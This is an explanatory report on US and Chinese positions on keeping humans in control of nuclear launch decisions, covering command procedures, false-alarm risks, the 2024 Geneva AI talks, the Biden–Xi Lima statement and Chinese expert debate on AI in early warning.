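# US and Chinese positions on human control over nuclear weapons launch decisions

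## How a nuclear launch is decided, and where both countries stood before 2024

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on the order. The United States and China each run such a system, and both are bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls its effort "intelligentization", the stage of modernization that follows mechanization and "informatization" (the spread of computers and networks). In November 2024, in Lima, Peru, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

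The United States and China have never published a shared definition of human control. The launch decision is also only one step in a sequence. Whoever makes it depends on machines and staff for the warning beforehand, and on other machines and staff to carry out the order afterwards.

### From sensor to launch

US launch procedure is better documented than China's. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a network of more than 250 components that must meet two opposing requirements. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network, and no weapon may ever detonate by accident or without that order.

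Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile through the middle of its flight. These sensors and the processing of their data make up early warning. In the next stage, assessment, staff compare the sensor data with intelligence, call the sensor sites to confirm the readings, and judge how likely it is that an attack is in progress, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. They look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. For North America, the assessment also depends on the judgment of one officer, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command.

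The result goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on an emergency conference call. The president hears the options, many of them war plans prepared in advance and reportedly kept in the "football", a satchel carried by an aide who stays close by. If time allows, the president can ask for a different option. The president alone makes the decision, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. General Mark Milley, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the chairman was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

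The president transmits the order by giving personal identifying codes to officers at the Pentagon. The order then goes to Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska responsible for US nuclear forces, and from there messages go out to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Submarines are the hardest to reach. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes about ten very-low-frequency stations around the world whose signals penetrate seawater, and aircraft that serve as relays in case an attack destroys the centers on the ground. In the last step, execution, crews launch the missiles or fly the bombers.

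China's sequence has the same outline, but its leaders have put strict control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' chances of surviving an attack, according to Cunningham (2019), *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*, which draws on PLA textbooks and newspapers. Top military leaders on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must authorize any nuclear use or rise in the alert level. According to The Washington Times (2024), a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, concluded that Xi, who chairs the commission, holds the ultimate authority. China has not published the legal framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other members could block an order.

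The order goes from the commission to the Rocket Force, the PLA branch that operates the land-based missiles, then to its bases and down to the launch companies. An automated command network, in use across the missile force since about 1998, lets headquarters skip levels in that chain. "Automated" means that computers carry orders, video and intelligence between people. As a last resort, an officer can deliver the order in person.

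Before a launch, China also had to join warheads to missiles, a step that US missiles on alert do not need. Cunningham writes that in peacetime the PLA kept warheads apart from missiles, in a central depot tunneled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, and sent them to missile units only when the leadership raised the alert level. The force had three alert levels: peacetime, preparing to carry out a launch order, and ready to carry one out. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimates that China still stored nearly all its warheads away from their launchers.

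### Where software can enter

Computers already do much of the work between the detection of a possible attack and the president's decision. Saltini and colleagues list programs that assess threats from raw sensor data, track the readiness of forces, set out options for commanders, and compose authenticated launch messages once a person has decided. Most of this is decision support, meaning software that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options to a person who then decides.

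AI could extend all of it. In warning, it could merge the feeds from many sensors, separate warheads from decoys and filter out false alarms. In decision support, it could recommend courses of action within moments and keep revising the target list as intelligence comes in. Saltini and colleagues base these expectations partly on inferences from official statements, because much of the system is secret.

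In all of these uses, a person still gives the order. The US phrase "human in the loop" means that a person must act at a given step before a process can continue, so it is uninformative unless the step is specified. A president could be in the loop and still be choosing among three options that one program picked, based on an attack report that another program wrote.

Dumbacher argues in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the main danger is AI that feeds inaccurate information into intelligence or command systems. Good training data for an early-warning model is hard to get because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Dumbacher, who worked on the Lima commitment while in the US government, also gives a reason not to overstate AI's present role: most upgrades now under way in the US arsenal replace analog equipment with digital and need not involve machine learning. The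 likely exceptions are planning, the integration of intelligence data, and early warning.

### Launch on warning and the time to decide

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after detecting an attack but before it lands. The reason for doing so is that missiles in silos, and the command system itself, might not survive the attack. But it leaves little time to check the warning, and bad information does the most harm when nobody can check it. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that. Detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch all have to happen in that time. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. A state that plans to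 ride out the attack and retaliate with its surviving weapons has no such deadline. It would suffer terrible damage before responding, but it would at least know whether the warning was true.

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning but does not depend on it. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, said that US forces could withstand a first strike and that the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", a term that means much the same as launch on warning.

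Critics would rather give up the option because the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that a president can already choose to wait, and is unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. They add that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Their argument depends heavily on people staying skeptical of a warning under extreme pressure.

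At least one officer has overruled a machine at the assessment step. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction, relying on knowledge that was not in the system's data. He reasoned that a genuine first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack.

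### Why better warning can still mislead

Basic probability supports Petrov's skepticism. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm, even from a very accurate warning system, will be false. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that a real attack would always set off the alarm.

| | Original system | After AI cuts false alarms a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless events registered | 100,000 a year | 100,000 a year |
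| Share wrongly flagged as attacks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| False alarms | 10 a year | 1 every ten years |
| Chance of a real attack | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The last row comes from dividing the expected number of real alarms in a year (0.001) by the expected number of all alarms (about 10 in the first case, about 0.1 in the second). The improvement is large and worth having, but 99 out of 100 alarms are still false. Officers who see only one alarm in a decade don't get the practice in doubting alarms that they would get from dismissing ten a year. They may also know that the software is extremely reliable, and so may trust the alarm more than the odds justify. The calculation doesn't show how far real crews would do so.

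The numbers are also averages over calm and tense years. In a grave crisis, a real attack is more likely, so a larger share of alarms would be true. A false alarm would therefore be most believable then, when it could also do the most damage.

The US practice of seeking two kinds of sensor evidence relies on similar reasoning. If radar wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms, the pair would do as well as the AI in the table. This works only while the two go wrong for different reasons. For example, sunlight on clouds can cause a satellite false alarm, but radar is unlikely to register it as a missile. If a single program merged both feeds before anyone looked at them, one flaw in the program could corrupt both, and the result would still look like independent confirmation to an officer.

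### What each government had pledged by the end of 2023

The American pledge on human control is one sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review, published on 27 October 2022. In it, the Department of Defense promised to always keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

"Informing" is the most far-reaching word in the promise. A promise about the decision alone would cover only the president, but this one also covers the warning and the options that the president receives. "Executing" extends it to the transmission of the order and the launch. But the department did not list which actions are "critical", and it set no standard for what the human "in the loop" must know or how much time the human must have. An officer who approved a computer's assessment after glancing at it for a few seconds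 would arguably satisfy the text.

The sentence also does not mention AI. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the administration filled that gap in October 2024 with a White House framework on AI in national security, which barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these same actions and allowed no waivers. Both documents state executive policy, which a later administration can rewrite.

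Britain and France had made a similar commitment, together with the United States, three months before the review came out. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper dated 29 July 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in the actions critical to informing and executing their nuclear decisions, which they called consistent with long-standing policy. China was not a party to that paper, though in January 2022 it had joined the three countries and Russia in affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

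Since 1964, China's declared policy has been never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, known as no first use. The United States has no such policy. It rejected one in its 2022 review, on the grounds that rivals' non-nuclear weapons could also do strategic-level damage to the country and its allies. Some US officials doubt China's promise. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, spoke of driving a truck through it. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, finds that China still appears to follow the policy in both doctrine and operations, and notes that Beijing restated it in a November 2025 white paper. Cheng also thinks Chinese leaders would probably consider abandoning it if their existence were threatened.

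China's no-first-use policy limits when it may launch nuclear weapons, but doesn't specify who or what may decide that China is under nuclear attack. A computer could order a retaliatory strike without violating the policy. But a launch based on a false alarm would be a first strike, even if China meant to retaliate. Cunningham found that Chinese strategists were arguing over this point by 2019. Some doubted that launch on warning was compatible with no first use, and others thought it imprudent because it left so little margin for error.

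At the time the argument was largely theoretical. China had no warning satellites, did not keep its missiles on launch-on-warning alert in peacetime, and would have had to bring its warheads out of storage before it could fire. This posture gave people time to intervene, but it was not a commitment about the role of machines. It has since come under strain as China acquires newer warning systems and moves toward what the PLA calls an early warning counterstrike. By the end of 2023, Beijing had made no pledge on AI to match the American one. A State Department official was still urging it to do so in May 2024, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

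## The Geneva talks and the Lima statement, May to November 2024

The Biden administration began seeking a shared commitment before 2024. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorize a nuclear strike without a human in the loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. That November, just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources who expected the presidents to promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads.

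The presidents made no such promise. The White House's summary of the meeting, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), records only that the two leaders wanted to address AI risks and improve AI safety through talks between their governments. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the talks in two sentences in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called the result "modest".

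Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* offers two reasons why Beijing may have held back. The United States had already made its pledge alone, so it had nothing new to give in exchange, and people tend to value an offer less when it comes from an adversary, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. China was not the only reluctant country. That same month the State Department cut a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary rules it was asking other countries to endorse. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's top arms control official, said the passage could have become a "stumbling block", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

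On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, another State Department arms control official, publicly put the request to Beijing and Moscow. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), he says that only a human being would ever make a US decision to use nuclear weapons, and that Britain and France had joined in saying so. He then says, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation." Dean left out the actions that inform and execute the decision, which the 2022 pledge had covered, so a Chinese statement about the decision alone would have met his request.

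Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* that China's defense ministry did not immediately respond. In February, Beijing had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty with one another.

### Geneva, 14 May

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side in Geneva. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The other American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent people from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone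 from its defense ministry.

Before the Geneva talks, US officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and had no particular deliverables in mind, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and any bargaining over US technology controls. Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that an official declined to "prejudge any specifics" when a reporter asked whether nuclear weapons would be a priority. One official said the US approach to AI safety would be more credible abroad if Washington seemed to be engaging seriously with China.

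Beijing would have preferred to talk about developing AI together, according to the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank quoted on the eve of the meeting in Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*. The Americans had already refused. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that China had other reasons to attend, since it could gain insight and influence and present itself as a responsible power.

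Zhao also said that China's policy experts supported keeping humans in the loop and limiting AI in nuclear weapon systems, but that the leadership found the topic "politically unappealing". He did not expect the talks to go far into military AI. Zhao was one scholar judging a closed system from outside, but if he was right, Beijing's reluctance to make a pledge was poor evidence that it wanted machines to make launch decisions.

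The two governments published separate readouts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson didn't say what misuse she meant. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It said China wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and had protested against US "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI, according to the translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Neither readout mentioned nuclear weapons. The governments issued no joint statement, and US officials had told reporters not to expect one.

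Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* later noted that China had put its America desk in charge of the talks rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. According to the newsletter, this suggests that Beijing used the talks to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel on risk.

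Nuclear weapons seem to have come up at the Geneva talks. According to The Washington Times (2024), Chhabra told a conference on 24 June that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that China did not accept this US position. The newspaper wrote that Beijing had rejected such limits during the talks. It quoted Chhabra directly on the US policy but only paraphrased him on China's refusal, so the exact terms that China rejected remain unclear.

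### From Geneva to Lima

Other nuclear diplomacy was going badly. In November 2023 the two countries had held their first arms control talks in nearly five years (Semafor, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). The Americans had proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline, and reduce the risk of clashes in space. On 15 May, the day after the Geneva meeting, Jenkins told a Senate committee that China had given no "substantive response" to any of these proposals and had declined to meet again (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*).

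On 17 July Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China was holding off on new arms control consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The State Department replied that linking the two "undermines strategic stability", according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). AI seemed to be one of the few nuclear subjects still open to discussion. Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, had said in June that China would not discuss limits on its growing arsenal but might discuss other nuclear issues, including AI.

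In September, about 60 of the nearly 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", but China did not sign. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the blueprint's nuclear clause, which calls for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment. The blueprint covered military AI in general, not just nuclear weapons as the headline suggests, and Beijing could have objected to any part of it. Zhao had told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it regards the word as politically charged, and the word appeared in the summit's title, Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

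The United States tightened its own rules in the meantime. On 24 October Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, largely to speed up its adoption. Sullivan, introducing it, said the country had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. Liang reported that the memorandum also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, 120 days to develop a way to test whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear dangers.

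The rule on launch decisions was in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Under the framework, the armed forces had to follow the Political Declaration, but the declaration no longer had a nuclear passage, so the framework needed its own nuclear rule. That rule barred agencies from removing the human from the steps that inform or execute a president's decision. Agencies could still use AI in those steps, for example to assess an attack or draft the options, provided that a person remained at each step. The American Civil Liberties Union criticized the framework as a whole for largely letting agencies decide how to manage the risks, without independent oversight.

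### The two Lima texts

American officials had been working toward a last Biden–Xi meeting since Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The presidents met in Lima on 16 November, two months before Biden left office. Sullivan told reporters there that the two countries had never made this statement on human control before.

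The agreement appears in separate American and Chinese readouts. The White House published the American one, and Han and Yang reported the Chinese one for Xinhua. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce, gives an official English version of the Chinese readout.

| | US readout | Chinese readout, original | Chinese readout, official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (roughly, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons should be maintained") | Biden and Xi "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
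| Where AI appears | In the sentences before and after | Earlier in the same sentence | In the sentences before |
| Aims for AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate, promote AI for good | Cooperate, promote AI for good | Cooperate, promote AI for good |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Nothing |

The commitment on nuclear weapons is almost identical in all three versions, which suggests that diplomats had settled the wording in advance. In Chinese, however, it is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, so it reads as part of an agreement on AI. In both English texts it is a separate sentence that does not mention AI, and readers have to infer the connection from the sentences nearby.

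None of the versions states outright that AI must not make the decision, but journalists reported the statement that way. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), for example, reported an agreement that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a fair reading, and Sullivan said the statement was about the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine.

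The two readouts differ more on military AI. The White House said both leaders stressed the need for prudent and responsible development, but the Chinese readout omits this, possibly because Beijing dislikes the word "responsible". The two governments published the same position on only one military use of AI, its role in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the 2022 American pledge also covers the actions that inform and carry out that decision. Hypothetical cases show how much this difference matters.

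A computer that detected an apparent attack and fired missiles without human approval would break the Lima commitment on any reading. Suppose instead that the computer merges satellite and radar data, reports a 95 percent chance that an attack is under way, and gives the leader two possible responses and six minutes to choose. This would meet the Lima commitment because the leader decides, but the American pledge would also require a person to take part in the assessment. The American pledge would also forbid software from then sending the order and launching the missiles with no crew involved, which the Lima commitment would arguably permit.

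A harder case is a system that a leader switches on in a crisis and that launches by itself if the leadership is killed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", that can reportedly do this. A government could argue that a human made the decision by switching it on. A critic could answer that the human had only authorized a machine to decide later, on evidence that no human would see. Neither government has defined "human control" or "decision", so the text gives no way to settle the argument.

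The presidents also did not provide for verification. Inspectors would need access to software inside some of each country's most secret systems, and engineers could change the code after the inspectors left. Counting missiles is easier because satellites can photograph silos. The statement has no legal force, since it is only a sentence in two press summaries, without signatures, ratification or penalties. It does not mention early warning or decision support, where AI is more likely to be used than in the launch decision itself. The summaries set no date for another round of AI talks.

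### A first step, or a free one

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan says the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. He was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described human control as a straightforward place to begin, because "you need to start somewhere."

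The best evidence for his view is how long China had resisted the principle. Reporters expected a pledge at Woodside, but none came. By Chhabra's account, China rejected the principle again in Geneva, and in September it did not join the Seoul blueprint. Two months later, Xi affirmed the principle in person. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called this "a big victory" for Biden. American officials asking for more could now cite Xi's commitment as well as their own. Chinese experts who, according to Zhao, had always favored the principle could cite Xi's commitment too.

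Skeptics could point out that neither government had to cancel a program, change a procedure or reveal anything about its command system. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, had predicted before Woodside that any agreement with China on AI would be "low-hanging fruit", and said of AI-controlled nuclear weapons that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". The United States already had a stricter rule at home. China's leaders already insisted on tight political control of their weapons, so they had little reason to give that control to a machine. The readouts contain no Chinese answer on the hotline or launch notifications, which would have required both militaries to do something.

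The Lima statement seems to have required no military concession from China, yet Beijing withheld its agreement for a year. The reason was probably political. China had to endorse a principle that Washington had been promoting, at a time when it was refusing to discuss its arsenal and protesting against US technology controls. The narrower wording may have helped. The Seoul blueprint covered "all actions" concerning nuclear use, whereas the Lima sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Chinese leaders already meant to keep for themselves. If this explanation is right, the statement is good evidence that Xi was willing to affirm the principle publicly, but weak evidence about how the PLA will design its warning and command software.

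When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He would not predict further steps and said that any would be up to Beijing. They would also depend on Donald Trump, who had just won the US presidential election. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that the new administration would carry the agreement forward.

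## The debate over AI in China's nuclear command and early warning, 2018 to 2026

The Lima statement addressed only one possible use of AI in China's nuclear command, which is ordering a launch. The PLA could leave that decision to people and still use AI to process warning data or propose options to leaders. Analysts have argued over all three uses since 2018, and evidence about one often reveals little about the others. For example, if PLA engineers publish a paper on recognizing missiles with a neural network, the PLA probably wants better warning, but the paper does not show that anyone wants AI to order a retaliatory launch.

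### Missed attacks and false alarms

In April 2018 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI by Lora Saalman, who studies Chinese nuclear policy. The Chinese writers were mainly concerned with false negatives, meaning real attacks that a warning system misses. Richter and Tom (2026) write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that this concern set the Chinese writers apart from US military analysts.

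Designers of any warning system must choose how strong a signal has to be before it counts as a missile. Lowering this threshold catches fainter attacks but causes more false alarms from sunlight and clutter. Better software can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but somebody still has to set the threshold, and a military that mostly fears missing an attack will set it low. Gady (2018), in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, quotes Saalman tracing this fear to a long-standing worry that some new technology or precision strike could catch China off guard. That worry is reasonable for a country with a small arsenal and a no-first-use pledge.

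Saalman surveyed technical and strategic journals, which show what Chinese researchers choose to publish but are a poor guide to how the PLA sets its alarms. Engineers who work on detection naturally write about failures to detect, and militaries do not publish their launch procedures in journals. A count of papers also gives a student's exercise the same weight as a study from a missile test base.

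Saalman told Gady that the journals contained relatively little about keeping a human in the loop, although a Chinese speaker at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, had called it a necessity. The lack of discussion in the journals is weak evidence, because someone writing about radar has no reason to discuss who may order a launch. In 2018 Saalman saw no sign that China would build AI directly into a nuclear weapon, and thought it more likely to be used in early warning, decision support and targeting. Saalman also thought Chinese planners understood that false data fed into their systems could set off a false alarm.

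Elsa Kania reached a similar view in 2019 in the Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, which looked for early signs that the PLA was exploring new technologies for early warning, decision support, targeting and secure communications. None of these four uses requires handing over the launch decision. Some of the technologies could make China more confident in its command system, which might be stabilizing, since a government that trusts its system to survive an attack has less reason to hurry. But Kania also warned that complex, untested technology could make miscalculation more likely.

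Cunningham, writing the same year, described automation that strengthened the leaders' control, such as the network that let them bypass levels of command. China probably also had technical controls to prevent unauthorized use. Its only early-warning sensors were ground-based radars on its own territory, though Cunningham expected more sophisticated systems to follow. With so few sensors, the PLA had little warning data for AI to process.

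### The move toward early warning counterstrike

China now has many more sensors and has moved toward early warning counterstrike, a posture close to launch on warning. In its December 2025 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon assessed that China uses infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars to support this posture. China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

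China's missile force is changing to allow a faster counterstrike. The Heritage Foundation reports that the PLA has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which need no fueling before launch. In December 2024, the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, as a counterstrike would require. The missiles in the silos may not have warheads, however, and China cannot launch a nuclear counterstrike in the minutes before an attack lands if its warheads are still in storage.

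Official Chinese writing has favored speed for a decade. A 2015 white paper on military strategy prioritized early warning and rapid response. Richter and Tom found that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, treats high alert for land-based missiles as a prerequisite for a more developed nuclear force and barely mentions false alarms. The command chain may also be shortening. A 2024 study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute concluded that orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites the study and adds that AI could help such a system sift large amounts of data and pass on the results in time.

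A shorter deadline makes AI more attractive, as a hypothetical example shows. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the PLA needs 10 minutes to detect and assess it and another 10 to transmit an order and launch, leaders have 10 minutes to decide. Software that cut detection and assessment to 5 minutes would give them 15. If the missile arrived in 15 minutes, they would have no time to decide even with the software, and planners would want to speed up every other step as well.

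American AI adds to the pressure. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote that better reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States could track mobile missile launchers. They argued that AI could do harm without making every launcher vulnerable, because leaders would feel more pressure to strike first if it made retaliation less credible. Other Chinese scholars doubt that the threat is so great. Drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against hardened silos, and oceans and mountain caves still hide submarines and launchers well, according to a 2020 article that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, summarized in June 2025.

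### Using AI on warning data

PLA researchers have done their most concrete work on warning data. Richter and Tom cite several studies by PLA-affiliated researchers on sensor fusion, in which software combines measurements from different sensors to judge whether an object is a ballistic missile. Researchers from units associated with a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, designed one such system to make recognition faster and more automatic. Studies from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models for the same purpose.

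Fusing sensor data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working if a sensor fails, and can save time. But it can deprive officers of the independent confirmation from satellites and radar that US procedure is designed to obtain. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm rule requiring two independent sources before a nuclear launch, although it now has the satellites and radars to support one.

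Richter and Tom have better evidence for what PLA researchers want than for what PLA duty officers do. They would take it as a sign of a two-source rule if officers treated a fused result as a supplement to check against the separate readings, or if each type of sensor had its own algorithm. They found few such signs in Chinese journals, but they acknowledge that the secrecy of the system rules out high confidence. China would have little reason to publish such a rule even if it had one.

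Most safeguards that Chinese experts propose are technical. In 2021, three researchers proposed combining several scans and searching for a target only where its track predicts it should be, so that random noise is less likely to be mistaken for a missile. In 2019 and 2020, researchers affiliated with the PLA and its Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes infrared satellites to raise false alarms and reviewed ways to suppress them. Saalman's 2018 finding therefore does not mean that Chinese engineers ignore false alarms.

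Richter and Tom found no comparable set of proposals for political or procedural safeguards, such as a rule delaying a launch until officers had made further checks. They suggest that the PLA prefers remedies that do not slow it down. Such proposals may also be missing because engineers write about engineering and the people who set procedures do not publish.

One officer's career gives their suggestion some support. According to a November 2025 publication that Richter and Tom cite, the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They do not specify the measures, which could have ranged from a redundant password to a serious check on unauthorized launches. The Rocket Force also operates conventional missiles, so the change need not have affected nuclear weapons. The praise is evidence that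 the force rewards speed, but not that it has removed people from nuclear decisions.

### What Chinese experts say about machines that advise

Chinese experts disagree about using AI to advise commanders. Supporters argue that commanders in a crisis could receive more information than they can absorb, and that AI could screen it and separate real warnings from false ones, giving people more time to think. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* goes further and foresees generative AI offering commanders possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

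In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the Foreign Ministry, argued in the Shanghai news outlet *The Paper* that AI in nuclear command would raise the risk of escalation through miscalculation and technical vulnerabilities. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites Zhang's article and a 2021 technical paper on the danger of contaminated training data. An adversary who knew how a model was trained could cause it to misclassify data by disguising missile launchers or planting misleading examples. Other Chinese writers worry that deepfakes of political or military leaders could reach a rival's intelligence service, and that good data on nuclear matters is scarce.

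Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance, argued in 2025 that leaders may doubt an AI system's conclusion in an emergency if they cannot see how the system reached it, and that this could slow their decision. This weakens the argument that AI saves time, because the minutes gained in processing could be lost to arguing about the result.

The clearest Chinese warning against automatic retaliation appeared in July 2021 in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Yuan attributes the article to Xu Lin, Lo Bingchi and Fan Huafeng. They cited two Cold War false alarms, one in 1980 and the 1983 alarm that Petrov dismissed, as reasons not to build systems that retaliate without human involvement. The article's publication shows that the argument was acceptable to print there, but it was not an order and did not commit the PLA to anything.

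In 2024, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel now at Tsinghua University, criticized Biden's nuclear policy and warned that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as also indirectly criticizing early warning counterstrike. Lower readiness would be a political safeguard that works regardless of the software's quality.

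In a survey of this literature published in May 2026, Yuan finds that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI and stress human intervention in nuclear command. They worry about shorter decision times, escalation based on corrupted data, and errors that nobody can predict or explain. Most see no clear sign that any nuclear-armed state intends to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. They expect AI to have more influence on the systems around the weapons, from early warning to missile defense.

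### How much each kind of evidence is worth

| | Letting AI order a launch | Using AI on warning data | Using AI to propose options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official policy | The Lima statement keeps the decision with humans | No specific public rule | No specific public rule |
| Individual authors | *PLA Daily* authors warn against it | Many see benefits, and some fear deception | Some see benefits, and others fear errors and manipulation |
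| Procurement | No public evidence | Interest in AI for sensing and intelligence, not specifically nuclear | Interest in AI decision support, not specifically nuclear |
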